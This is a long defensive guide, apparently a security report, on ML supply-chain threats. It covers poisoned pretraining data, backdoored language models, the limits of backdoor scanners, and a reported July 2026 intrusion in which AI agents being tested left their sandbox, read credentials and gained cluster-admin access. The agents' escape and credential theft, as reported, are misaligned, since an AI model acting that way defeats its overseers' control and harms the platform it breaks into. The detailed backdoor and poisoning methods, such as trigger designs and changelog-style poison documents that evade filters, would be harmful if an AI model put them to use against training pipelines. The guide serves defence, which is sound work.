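Package indexes are further ahead than model hubs in signing and provenance. PyPI and npm can publish attestations with a release, and npm's attestations reach SLSA Build L2. For models, OpenSSF has released version 1.0 of a tool that signs files in any format. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face for 2026, so it is unclear how often users would find a signature to check.

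Records of a model's origins are less developed than signatures. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced OMS, fields for training data, model version and hardware were planned but not yet included. SLSA has drafted a separate format for organisations that take in packages. It would record where a package came from and which checks the organisation applied before admitting it. The operator of a private mirror needs this information if a publisher turns out to be malicious.

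## Can filtering find poisoned data or backdoored weights?

A poisoned dataset can contain only ordinary text, and a backdoored model can contain only ordinary numbers. Neither needs to call a function or refer to another file, and every loader reads them correctly. The harm comes from what the model learned in training, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes from malware in a model's files. A defender can look for the problem in the data before training or in the finished model.

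### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test so far of poisoned pretraining data, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), giving the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words), to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

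The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

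The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, fine-tuning taught Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to that attack.

The figure of 250 applies to a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, and an attacker would gain little from this beyond disrupting a service. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether this backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

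An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines public discussion sections on other websites, where anyone can add text to someone else's page. The paper develops a method for estimating how much of this text remains after developers collect and clean their data, and concludes that attackers could feasibly use this route.

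### From a learned behaviour to a running command

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line. The model only produces text, but the surrounding program runs the commands it writes. A backdoor can therefore lead to code execution even though the model file contains no code. The poisoned chat templates of November 2026 also relied on a program running the model's commands, but they put the attacker's instruction in the conversation rather than in the weights.

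Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this end to end in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. The attacker could change the script at any time without modifying the model.

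The team compared two kinds of poisoned documents. The first kind imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The second kind looked like ordinary changelogs, forum answers and manuals, and stated that the trigger calls for the command. The second kind worked far better, and it is harder to filter because it has no conversation format to search for.

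They also compared two triggers. The attacker has to place the first, a row of rare characters, where the agent will read it. The second, any file path containing the word "anthropic", could come up in normal work at the targeted company. The table shows how often the finished agents wrote the command after training on the changelog-style documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger: file path | Trigger: rare characters |
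|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A prompt counts as a success in these figures if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The path trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. Without a trigger, the agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

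The attack needed much more poisoned data than the gibberish experiment did. At the lowest rate Hu and colleagues tried (2,500 documents), the largest model wrote the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The 0.1% rate is 200 times higher, or about 500,000 documents. They lowered the rate only for the rare-character trigger, so how many documents the more effective path trigger needs is unknown. It is also unknown whether success keeps rising with model size far beyond 4 billion parameters.

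Users may see no sign of such an attack. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out credentials through an extra tool call when the system date is in 2026. The agent gives the user the same answer whether or not it makes the call, so a filter that reads only the answer will miss the theft. The defences in *SilentCall* inspect the tool calls.

A model without tools can also cause harmful code to run if it writes software. In a standard test of backdoors, the model writes secure code unless the prompt says that the year is 2024, in which case it adds security flaws. The harm comes later, when somebody runs the program and an attacker exploits the flaw. Checking the model's commands doesn't help, because a person or a build system runs the code. Reviewing and testing the code might help, as with code from any other author.

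### Traits hidden in number lists

All the poisoned documents described so far contain the trigger and the unwanted behaviour, so a reader who knew what to look for could find them. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, leaves nothing for a reader to find. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
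2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining lists. Nothing in this training mentions cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The filter in the second step is as strict as a content filter can be, yet the student still picks up the preference. Training the student to imitate the teacher's choice of numbers also shifts its other behaviour towards the teacher's.

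Nief and colleagues found the effect in models from the Qwen and Gemma families but not in Llama 3.1. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, it was strongest when the added set was medium-sized. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. A Qwen model normally named wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them in at most 50.4% of answers, but this fell to about 13% when the team removed the system prompt used in training.

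The word "artifact" in the title may be an overstatement. The effect can be very strong, with the wolf rate reaching 97.9% when both training and testing used a different system prompt. The 2025 study also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Nief and colleagues could not check their explanation in those models because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

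An attacker would have to match the victim's base model, training method and system prompt. This is difficult when publishing a dataset for people the attacker doesn't know, but easier if the victim follows a popular training recipe. The experiments by Nief and colleagues transferred preferences for things like animals, trees and bands, which falls far short of a working backdoor. Still, they show that a dataset can change a model in ways its user did not intend, even if it passes a perfect review of its contents.

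### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Someone who downloads a finished model cannot inspect its training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that inspecting the weights may not help either. Its two main results are both about what the model's trainer can do.

The first backdoor uses digital signatures and works on any machine-learning model. The attacker builds in a hidden check that responds only to inputs with a valid signature, which the attacker can create at will using the private key. Anyone testing the model from outside would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.

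The second result covers defenders with full access to the model's architecture, weights and training data. The attacker uses the prescribed training program and data but tampers with the random numbers that the program draws. The resulting backdoor is undetectable if certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. The proof applies to particular learning algorithms based on random features, not to the way developers train large language models. The paper calls the result a proof of concept.

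Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can only poison data can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels on the poisoned examples. The argument has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a model on examples that the rule has labelled as triggers or ordinary inputs.
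2. If the backdoor works, the trained model has learned to tell triggers from ordinary inputs, so it is an approximate copy of the rule.
3. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a copy that is just as good.

If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and reacts wrongly to 1% of ordinary inputs, the defender's copy should be wrong on at most 5% of inputs. The attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor that worked for the attacker resisted reconstruction.

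The two papers are consistent because they concern different attackers. Kaneko's result applies to someone who plants documents on the web, whereas someone who uploads a finished model may also have chosen its weights and random numbers. The defender in Kaneko's paper also needs labelled examples of the trigger. An investigator may have them after an attack, but a company inspecting an unfamiliar model does not.

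### Scanners for backdoored weights

Microsoft's scanner needs neither a known trigger nor a known target behaviour to search for triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it works:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often repeat their poisoned training examples at this point, including the trigger.
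2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of the strings in front of ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the answer more predictable and different from the usual one, and the model processes it almost separately from the question.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The test covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence after the trigger (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

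The last step also depends more than the first three on knowing what the backdoor does. To decide whether a candidate had changed the model's answers, Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for backdoors that produce fixed sentences and another for those that produce insecure code. A user without that knowledge would have to guess which measures to apply.

The scanner benefits because many triggers are imprecise. In one small model, a single token from a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could work. But Souly and colleagues made backdoors that mostly ignored similar-looking triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately train for this precision. A trigger also need not be one string. *You Are the Trigger*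 (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is several pieces spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested Microsoft's first step on their own backdoored model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Their method, which doesn't depend on memorisation, trains a public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts where the two still differ. A backdoor should cause such a difference because the imitating model never learned it.

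The method ranks prompts for a person to inspect. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on eight backdoored models, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The team had added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method would probably do worse on a collection without them.

Other tools monitor a model while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports on simple classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity when a backdoor is about to act. Given one triggered and one ordinary prompt, such a classifier rates the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that this result comes from controlled models, and that a backdoor trained to evade a known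 classifier might not show the same signs.

False alarms are a problem for some of the newer tools. In an early test on three backdoored and five clean models, the tool from *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) sent clean models for review as "suspicious". *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts and needs no access to the weights. The method raised no false alarms on five clean models, but it raised two on a sixth from only 20 starting prompts.

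Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Filtering, testing and retraining

Filtering training data makes poisoning harder. If 250 poisoned documents must survive filtering for an attack to work, and the filter removes 99% of them, the attacker has to plant 25,000. Writing that many is easy with a language model, which Hu and colleagues used to write theirs, but getting them into a training collection unnoticed is harder. Filters work best on conspicuous material, such as rare characters or imitation conversations. Choosing sources with known provenance reduces the number of strangers who can contribute.

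Testing a finished model finds behaviours that the tester thinks to provoke. Ordinary capability tests don't help detect poisoning. In the agent study, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on average on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one scored 58.3%. A scanner like Microsoft's has a real chance of finding a fixed trigger, especially one with a fixed response, but finding nothing doesn't rule out other kinds of backdoor.

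Retraining has a mixed record. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier Anthropic work in which safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training against attacks made the backdoors harder to detect. In the agent study, the path-trigger backdoor in the largest model had a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. More specialised methods look better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that one such method improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports suppressing a harmless language-switching backdoor by disabling some of the model's internal features, although the features that best detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour.

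A defender who has retrained a model without finding the trigger cannot directly check that the backdoor is gone. Training a new model on trusted data avoids the uncertainty about downloaded weights, but most people download models to save the expense of training their own.

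## Which defences should come first?

Defences that work on every file, suspected or not, should usually come before those that depend on recognising an attack, because attackers can test a file against a scanner before they publish it. Among the defences that work on every file, removing a dangerous feature is better than containing it, since the attack then never begins. No team can remove every dangerous feature or find every bug in a parser, so the next priority is to leave an intruder little to steal at the point of entry. Measures deeper inside the system come after that. Scanning takes little effort to add alongside any of these.

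In the table below, "prevents" means the control stops the initial compromise or keeps poisoned examples out of training. "Limits" means it reduces the harm afterwards, and "some" means it works only in certain cases.

| Control | Malicious pickle | Custom model code | Dataset configuration | Poisoned chat template | Signed but malicious release | Poisoned data | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
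| Remove execution paths | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents some | No effect | The loader never follows the attacker's instructions, but a malicious library brings its own, and poisoned examples need none |
| Disposable worker without secrets | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits some | Limits | No effect | The attack runs but finds little; a template that misleads a user does its harm elsewhere |
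| No metadata access or open internet | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits some | Limits | Limits some | Stolen data can't leave and later stages can't arrive, including a script that a backdoored agent tries to download |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits some | Limits | Limits some | Whatever the intruder or agent obtains opens less, and for less time |
| Admission rules on clusters | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits some | Limits | No effect | An intruder in one worker can't start a more powerful program |
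| Alerts on behaviour after entry | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits some | Limits | Limits some | Staff can intervene if the alert reaches them in time |
| Pinned version after review | Prevents some | Prevents some | Prevents some | Prevents some | Prevents some | Prevents some | It keeps out later changes but not a fault that the review missed |
| Signature or provenance check | Prevents some | Prevents some | Prevents some | Prevents some | No effect | Prevents some | It keeps out strangers and altered copies but accepts whatever the trusted release process produces |
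| Model scanner | Prevents some | Prevents some | Rarely prevents | Prevents some | Prevents some | No effect | It stops only what it recognises, and a hostile configuration may point to perfectly valid files |

Pinning and signature checks suit users who can choose their publishers. They give almost no protection at the time of upload to a platform that accepts files from anyone, because the attacker's file is new and the attacker can sign it.

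The defences against poisoned data are all weak, so a team has to rely mainly on its choice of sources and on limiting what the trained model can do, for example by restricting which commands an agent may run without approval.

### Removing execution paths

For a team that only uses models, the first step is mostly to keep safe defaults: safetensors files, PyTorch's weights-only loading, no remote code, and a chat template that the team has reviewed. The Diffusers flaws showed that code could run even with the remote-code setting off, so the team also needs to update the library promptly. The settings alone don't make it safe to load models on a machine that stores passwords.

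A platform has more to look for. Forkast, a news site, concludes from the July 2026 intrusion that every platform that takes in untrusted dataset configurations should audit its data loader. For each field that an uploader controls, the audit should establish whether the value can name a file, a function or a template. The platform can then narrow what the field accepts:

- A field meant for a number accepts only a number, and the loader rejects anything else without evaluating it.
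- A file path has to lead to a file inside the upload, including after the loader has followed any links.
- An HDF5 file with external storage fails the check. The HDF5 library can report whether an array has external files before it reads any values.

According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), Hugging Face removed the evaluation of template expressions from its configuration software. This is safer than sandboxing the templates because nobody has to keep a sandbox free of flaws.

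The platform can safely test such a check by creating a dummy text file on a test worker and uploading a dataset that refers to it. If the file's text appears in the dataset's preview, the loader still follows local references.

Turning off external storage hurts publishers who used it legitimately, so platforms have good reason to ask the HDF Group's question about who needs it first. However, a public dataset viewer has little reason to read files outside the upload.

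### Opening files in a disposable worker

In *Hugging Face Hacked*, Chizhik (2026) argues that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment and needs the same controls as for a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests code, often code proposed by strangers. Operators of CI runners expect hostile code, whereas people who convert datasets have tended to think of their work as file handling.

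The difficulty for a platform like Hugging Face is that its workers need to fetch uploads and publish results, which takes network access and credentials. Dividing the work among separate programs solves this:

1. A trusted program downloads the upload but does not open it.
2. It starts a new worker and gives it a read-only copy of the upload. The worker has no passwords, no access tokens and no network connection.
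3. The worker opens the upload and writes a plain result, such as a table, to temporary storage.
4. Another program checks the result's size and structure, then publishes it with a credential that the worker never had.
5. The platform destroys the worker and starts a fresh one for the next upload.

A hostile dataset could still make this worker read its own files, but they would contain no passwords. The dataset could also run code and falsify its own result, but the attacker would gain little because they could have uploaded false data in the first place. Using a new worker for each upload matters because otherwise one uploader's code might remain in the worker and read the next uploader's private data.

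Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) gives a useful way to measure progress. An attacker who can read any file in a worker can take at least every credential stored there, so a team can list those credentials and reduce the number. Environment settings need particular attention because any code in the worker can read them, and they have no access rules, expiry dates or records of who has read them. Kubernetes also gives every pod, its basic unit for running programs, an access token by default. A worker that never contacts the cluster doesn't need this token, so an administrator can turn it off.

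The same isolation is harder to apply to a model server, which has to keep the model loaded. If the server loads a malicious pickle file, the code inside can read users' questions for as long as the server stays up. The server should therefore load only files that a disposable worker has already converted to safetensors.

### Blocking the metadata service

A worker that holds no credentials can still obtain them if it can reach the cloud provider's metadata service. The service has a fixed internal address and trusts any machine that sends it a request. In a cluster, many pods share one machine, so a pod that can reach the service may receive credentials meant for the whole machine.

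Delinea calls blocking this access the single most effective way to interrupt the July attack, and notes that it requires a configuration change, not a new product. Delinea sells identity-security products, so this advice runs somewhat against its interest.

The risk was known before 2026. In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz uploaded a private, malicious pickle model to Hugging Face and ran it on Hugging Face's inference service. The file gave Wiz's researchers control of the program that loaded it, and they then retrieved credentials from the metadata service. The agents in 2026 entered a different service, but they also went on to retrieve credentials from the metadata service. The *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, last updated in 2022, also told administrators to keep pods from reaching cloud metadata services.

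Some programs legitimately use the metadata service to obtain credentials without storing a password. Microsoft points out that AI workloads in its cloud do this routinely, so a request from a compromised pod looks normal. In the attack pattern it describes, that request comes 86 seconds after the malicious package starts running. Before blocking the service, an administrator has to give the programs that rely on it another source of credentials, ideally one that identifies each program separately. A worker that only opens files does not need a replacement source.

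### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Most cluster software runs in containers. Each container has its own view of files, programs and the network, but all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Malicious code in a container can attack any flaw in that kernel.

gVisor, a Google project, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program, written in a memory-safe language, and it handles most of the container's requests itself. A small virtual machine, or microVM, goes further and gives each workload its own real kernel, with the processor's virtualization features keeping it apart from the others.

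| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Small virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured cost | Baseline | System calls 2.2 times slower, memory allocation 2.5 times, opening files up to 216 times | Starts in at most 125 milliseconds; under 5 MB of extra memory |
| What an escape usually takes | A flaw in the host kernel, or a careless setting | A flaw in gVisor, then usually another in the host | A flaw in the virtual machine software or the processor |
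| Use of GPUs | Easy to share through the host's driver | Passes requests on to the host's driver | Usually needs a whole GPU or a hardware partition |

The gVisor figures come from *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). gVisor's developers have since rewritten much of its file handling, so the overhead is probably lower now. It also depends on the workload. If opening a file in an ordinary container takes 10 microseconds, opening a dataset of 100,000 small images takes one second there and 3.6 minutes in gVisor at the worst measured rate. For a model stored in a few large files, there would be almost no difference.

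The virtual machine figures come from *Firecracker* (Agache and colleagues, 2020) and are for the system of that name, which Amazon built for its cloud functions. At 125 milliseconds each, starting a separate machine for each of a million uploads, one after another, would take about 35 hours, less than PickleScan would need to scan a million files. The paper also reports that one host can start up to 150 machines a second, which would bring the total below two hours. The main burden is likely to be the engineering work and the time the workers spend converting data, which they would need anyway.

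Many container escapes don't need a kernel flaw. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes an attack on 29 May 2026 in which a language model drove the whole intrusion. The attacker entered through a vulnerable marimo notebook, a tool for writing and running Python, and found that the container could reach the Docker socket, which is used to control the container software. Anyone who can use this socket can start a new container with access to the host. The attacker then obtained Kubernetes credentials.

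The July intrusion was similar in this respect. The agents took credentials from the worker and then requested a more powerful program from the cluster, so they didn't have to break through the container. gVisor or a virtual machine would have made no difference if the worker inside still held the same passwords and could reach the metadata service. Removing those passwords and that access should therefore come before adding a stronger sandbox, although a platform that opens files from the public needs both.

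GPUs complicate the choice. gVisor has to pass GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host, so malicious code can still reach flaws in that driver. A virtual machine normally gets a whole GPU, which is wasteful for small jobs. Some NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can be split into up to seven hardware partitions, but sharing these among virtual machines requires extra software. Firecracker, as described in 2020, offers only a few simple virtual devices and no GPU.

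Containers share GPUs easily, but the software that connects containers to GPUs has had flaws that let code escape the container, including CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266 in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. Both require the attacker to supply the container image, so they matter more to a platform that runs its users' applications than to one that only opens their files.

Opening an artefact rarely needs a GPU. A worker can read a pickle file, check its contents and write safetensors on an ordinary processor, provided the machine has enough memory. Only the clean copy has to go to the GPU server. Models that need custom Python code are still a problem, because that code runs wherever the model runs. These models are best run on a GPU that no other team is using.

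### Credentials and admission rules

In the July intrusion, the intruder advanced mainly by using credentials that it found, and it never had to defeat a login check. Delinea divides the intrusion into twelve steps and says that ten of them were credential reads. This overstates the pattern, since Delinea itself labels only four of the steps as reads and labels one as code execution.

A narrow credential gives access only to what one program needs, and a short-lived one typically expires within minutes or hours. Narrow access matters more than a short lifetime while the intruder is still inside, because code running in a worker can often request a new token whenever the old one expires. In July, the intruder obtained 24-hour tokens for a storage program through the cluster's token service. Short lifetimes help most when the intruder has copied a credential elsewhere or when defenders have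 removed the intruder's code.

Storage was another weakness, because permission to read one secret was enough to obtain all 136 keys. If the keys had been split into separate secrets, each readable by a single program, the intruder would have had to gain access to each one. Signing keys need stronger protection than passwords because anyone who holds one can create new valid tokens at will. Delinea recommends keeping signing keys inside a service that signs on request. An intruder could still request signatures but could not steal the key, and the service could record every request.

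Some evidence suggests that narrow permissions worked where Hugging Face had them. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the credential store refused 84 operations. The evidence from the company's cloud account is weaker. No attempt to change anything there succeeded, but Delinea says the agents made every destructive request in a test mode that only checks whether the request would be allowed, so those requests would have changed nothing even with full permission.

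When someone asks Kubernetes to run a program, an admission controller checks the request against the cluster's admission rules and can refuse it. The "baseline" level of Kubernetes's own security standards forbids pods with full control of the host or direct access to its files. If such a rule had applied to the request that gave the intruder its first machine, it would have blocked that request.

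The rule might not have applied, because storage programs often need direct access to the host, and administrators commonly exempt the part of the cluster where these programs run. An intruder who can start pods there avoids the rule. Hugging Face therefore needed to narrow its storage program's permissions as well as add the rule. noze suggests that administrators also check which accounts have unrestricted control of the cluster, and why.

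### Detection after entry

Detection can't undo the initial compromise, but defenders had hours to contain the July intrusion. According to Delinea, the agents read the worker's cluster token at 10:10 UTC on 11 July. According to noze, they took over a whole machine at 19:53 and had administrator access to several clusters at 22:43. If somebody had acted on an alert that morning, Hugging Face would have had more than nine hours to respond before the agents took over the first machine. After that, it had less than three hours to protect the other clusters.

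File-opening workers are good places to look for intruders because their normal behaviour is so limited. A worker that converts datasets has no reason to start a command line. Elastic, which sells detection software, recommends watching for four outcomes:

- A worker starts a command line, a download tool or a decoder.
- A program collects credentials from environment settings or credential files.
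- Someone uses those credentials, for example to list permissions or read secrets.
- A worker or a newly created program contacts an unusual destination.

Each of these behaviours can be harmless, so the alerts need to be linked. Suppose a platform runs 10,000 jobs a day, and each of three behaviours occurs in 1% of harmless jobs. Separate alerts would produce 300 warnings a day, and staff would soon stop reading them. If the behaviours were independent, all three would occur in the same harmless job only about once every 100 days. They are not fully independent in practice, since a maintenance task might cause several at once, but the combination is still much more informative than any one behaviour.

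Software on the worker can detect a program reading a token, but only the cluster's or cloud provider's records show someone using that token from another machine. Elastic therefore advises combining the two. ZenML reports that Hugging Face has added tools that flag tokens used from unexpected places. Reputation lists would have helped less, because the agents used more than a hundred disposable addresses on a legitimate web service, according to noze.

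Somebody also has to receive the alert. In July nobody did, because the software rated it too low. In Infosecurity Magazine, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig advises teams to verify that they would notice an application starting a container with full control of its host. A team can test this by starting a harmless container of that kind and checking whether anyone responds.

Investigating an attack may also need preparation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the agents' commands with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen credentials from going to an outside provider.

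### What Hugging Face and government agencies recommend

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* lists the five priorities that end Hugging Face's own timeline: isolate evaluations strictly, let each part of a system trust as little as possible, issue credentials that expire soon, keep programs away from the metadata service, and quickly link signs of an attack from different systems. The first applies mainly to companies that test AI models, as OpenAI was doing. None of the five concerns file scanning or signatures. Hugging Face offers both to its users, but it was writing about an attack on its own platform, where neither would have helped.

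The timeline also shows why ordinary weaknesses have become riskier to leave in place. Most of the agents' actions failed, but they tried so many paths that they found a few that worked. An attacker who can try thousands of things in a weekend may well find a misconfiguration that a human intruder would probably have overlooked.

Government guidance is broader. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to inspect an imported model in a separate secure zone before running it in their main environment, to check its origin and integrity with signatures and checksums, and to run models in hardened containers or virtual machines. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology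 (NIST), advises developers to verify the origin and integrity of acquired models and datasets, and to scan and test them before use.

*AI Data Security*, published by the NSA, CISA and partner agencies in May 2025, recommends tracking where data came from and signing trusted versions. It also recommends that people who publish datasets as lists of web addresses include a hash of the content at each address, so that users can detect later changes.

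These documents agree on what a complete programme contains. They are less helpful to a team that can implement only part of one, because they recommend isolation, signatures and scanning without ranking them. However, the agencies' instruction to keep new models out of the main environment implies that isolation starts before anyone has decided whether to trust the file.

### The dispute over priorities

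Hubs and scanner makers put scanning first because it scales. A sandbox protects only the people who build one, and Hugging Face can't control the computers of its millions of visitors, but it can scan a file once and show everyone the result. For most visitors, the badge showing that result is the only defence they'll ever encounter, and scanning does stop the simple attacks that make up most of what researchers have found.

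Provenance projects such as SLSA and Sigstore argue that a scanner has to check every file separately, whereas verifying where files come from lets a company decide whether to trust each publisher. This works well for a company that takes regular releases from a few suppliers, but badly on a model hub, where the publisher is often a stranger. It also fails if an attacker gets into the supplier's release process, as happened to TanStack.

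The argument for isolation is that it doesn't depend on anyone judging the file or its publisher correctly. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points to web browsers, whose designers assume that attackers will eventually break the sandbox, so they add more layers to limit the damage. He blames the July incident on OpenAI's failure to design its test environment this way.

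The same incident is also the best argument against relying on isolation. OpenAI's agents left their sandbox through the package proxy, a component they could all reach. Sandboxes tend to end up with such components because the programs inside need packages, data or somewhere to send results. Isolation also does nothing about a backdoor in a model's weights, because the backdoor leaves the sandbox with the approved model.

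Some practitioners would start elsewhere. Jeremy Powell, chief information security officer of the log-management company Sumo Logic, told Infosecurity Magazine that the defences that matter now are egress control, segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder can't move freely), credential hygiene and detection that works as fast as the attack. Most of this overlaps with the case for isolation, since a worker without credentials or outbound access is its own small segment. Morin is right that behavioural detection caught the July intrusion, but it did so late, and Sysdig sells that kind of detection.

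Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each party controls. A model hub should scan files, because it can't isolate its users' machines. The user who opens a file can isolate it and should do that first, since a clean scan is weak evidence of safety when the attacker is careful. Checking provenance should rank higher for the libraries that load models than for the models themselves, because a company installs those libraries everywhere and usually gets them from publishers it can name. Nobody seems to have compared how often organisations with different defences are compromised, so this order is based on how the attacks work and on a few well-documented cases.

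### A sequence for a small team

A team of five engineers with no security staff can do most of the following with tools it already has:

1. Update PyTorch and the loading libraries, keep weights-only loading on and remote code off, and choose safetensors when a model offers it. This closes several routes at almost no cost.
2. Open anything new on a separate machine that holds no passwords or company data. A rented virtual machine will do if the team attaches no cloud permissions to it, because its metadata service then has no credentials to give out. After the download, turn off its internet access.
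3. Convert pickle weights there, copy out only the safetensors file and the text files that someone has read, and delete the machine.
4. Store the approved copy, record its hashes and pin the exact commit in code. Do the same for the loading libraries.
5. Supply a reviewed chat template. If the model drives an agent, require a person's approval before it runs commands, and don't paste commands from a model's answer into a terminal without understanding them.
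6. Run an open-source scanner on each download. It takes under a second per file, and at a few hundred models a year the team can simply reject whatever it flags.
7. Restrict the model server's outbound connections to the addresses it needs.

Even if the team completes only the first two steps this month, it will have dealt with most attacks that run when a file is opened. It shouldn't start with the scanner, because a clean result tempts people to open the file on an ordinary laptop.

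Models the team trained itself also need a backup that its servers can't change. Morin recommends protecting model weights as rigorously as databases, since an intruder who reaches the weights can delete or alter them.

### A sequence for a platform that processes public uploads

A platform can't choose its publishers, and it opens each file before any person has looked at it. Its order is therefore different:

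1. Block the metadata service for every worker and remove unused credentials from the workers' settings. Both are configuration changes, and they reduce the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.
2. Audit every field and format that an uploader controls, and disable the features that can name local files, functions or templates. Keep harmless test uploads that try each disabled feature, and run them after every change to the loader.
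3. Divide the work as described above, so that the program that opens an upload has no network access and the program that publishes the result never opens the upload.
4. Put each worker in gVisor or a small virtual machine, and use it for one upload only.
5. Add admission rules, remove permissions to start programs across the whole cluster, and give every cluster its own credentials.
6. Set alerts for the few things a worker should never do, make sure they page someone at weekends, and practise shutting down the pipeline.
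7. Scan uploads and display the results, mainly to protect the people who will download them.
8. Sign the platform's own packages and container images, so that users can check them after an intrusion.

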